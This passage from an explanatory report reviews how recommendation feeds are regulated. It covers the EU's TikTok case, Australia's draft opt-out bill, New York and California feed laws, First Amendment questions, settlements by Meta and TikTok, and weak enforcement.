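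Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. They said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't design around them. This makes the results hard for outsiders to judge, although TikTok can examine the evidence and reply.

In October 2025, the Commission adopted preliminary findings against TikTok on researcher access, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

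The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a formula that gave 99% of its weight to engagement and 1% to a survey might comply without changing the feed much.

### Australia's proposed opt-out

Australia published a draft Digital Duty of Care Bill on 8 September 2026. Its "My Feed, My Way" plan would require platforms to ask users in a pop-up message whether they want to opt out of algorithmic recommendations. The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* reports that people who opt out would see content from friends and accounts they follow, and that platforms could be fined up to A$109 million. The draft would also require platforms to protect children from harms such as content that promotes eating disorders. Biometric Update's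 *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability* reports that approved academics would get data for safety research.

The Australian bill's details are less settled than the publicity suggested. The bill refers to "user empowerment tools" but does not yet specify them (Angus, Burgess and Third, 2026, *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*).

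A pop-up should reach many more people than a setting that is hard to find in a menu. To prove compliance, a platform would need to show that both choices are equally easy, that the opt-out persists after updates, and that recommended posts don't gradually return. The effect on users may still be modest. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching off X's algorithm didn't undo the follows it had encouraged, so someone who opts out late could still see mostly the same sources.

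### American laws and settlements

New York and California have passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. New York's SAFE for Kids Act became law in June 2024, but its feed rules take effect only 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final regulations. The attorney general proposed regulations in September 2025.

California's SB 976 initially covers users a platform knows are minors. From January 2027, the law as passed also requires platforms to take reasonable steps to determine users' ages. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand after the industry group NetChoice challenged it, but blocked a rule about hiding like counts. To comply with either law, a platform would need evidence that it identifies minors accurately and that their viewing histories don't affect their feeds. Checking ages may require platforms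 to collect more personal data from all users.

US courts have only partly settled whether such laws restrict speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression. It expressly left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression. A platform therefore has a stronger constitutional argument if it defends its ranking as editorial judgement than if it says the ranking only predicts clicks.

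Settlements have produced quicker changes. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay roughly $18 billion to settle claims by US states and to limit how long young users can scroll, according to Mint's *Australia picks new fight with social media cos?*. In September TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and set time limits for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Because these are settlements, no court had to decide whether the feeds caused the alleged harm. A time limit does not change the ranking, so teenagers may see the same kinds of videos for less time.

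### Speech, usefulness and enforcement

The US government has criticised European enforcement as censorship, and the dispute has led to tariff threats, according to Cyprus Mail's *Addictive TikTok charged with breaching EU rules* (2026). EU officials reply that the TikTok case isn't about removing content. Similarly, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says in InDaily's *Aussies given chance to opt-out of tech giant algorithms* (2026) that the opt-out plan gives control to people rather than government.

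These replies work better for some measures than for others. An opt-out, or a ban on using viewing time as a signal, applies regardless of topic. A duty to show fewer videos about sadness targets lawful speech by topic, and could reduce the reach of someone describing their recovery from depression. The duty might also isolate viewers, as hiding toxic posts seems to have done in the Warwick study.

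Restrictions can also make feeds less useful. In Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein is grateful for recommendations of new books in his field and wants a right not to be manipulated, rather than an end to personalisation. YouTube adopted viewing time partly because clicks rewarded misleading titles, so dropping it could bring that problem back. A platform could reduce this risk by ignoring viewing time only for sensitive themes, though it would then need to classify them. Some limits may make a feed more useful. A 17-year-old quoted in the Harvard Gazette article saw posts about school proms at every refresh and wanted to see something else.

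Enforcement is the weakest part so far. Világgazdaság reports that by early November the EU had accused TikTok five times of breaking its rules but had not fined it. One of those cases, on advertising transparency, ended in binding commitments in December 2025, so proceedings can change a platform's conduct without a fine. *Australians could opt out of social media algorithms under new law*, in The Straits Times, reports that more under-16s were using apps such as Instagram and TikTok in August despite Australia's ban. Australia's proposed maximum fine, about US$79 million, is less than a hundredth of what Meta could face in Europe, so for the largest companies, paying it may cost less than losing engagement.
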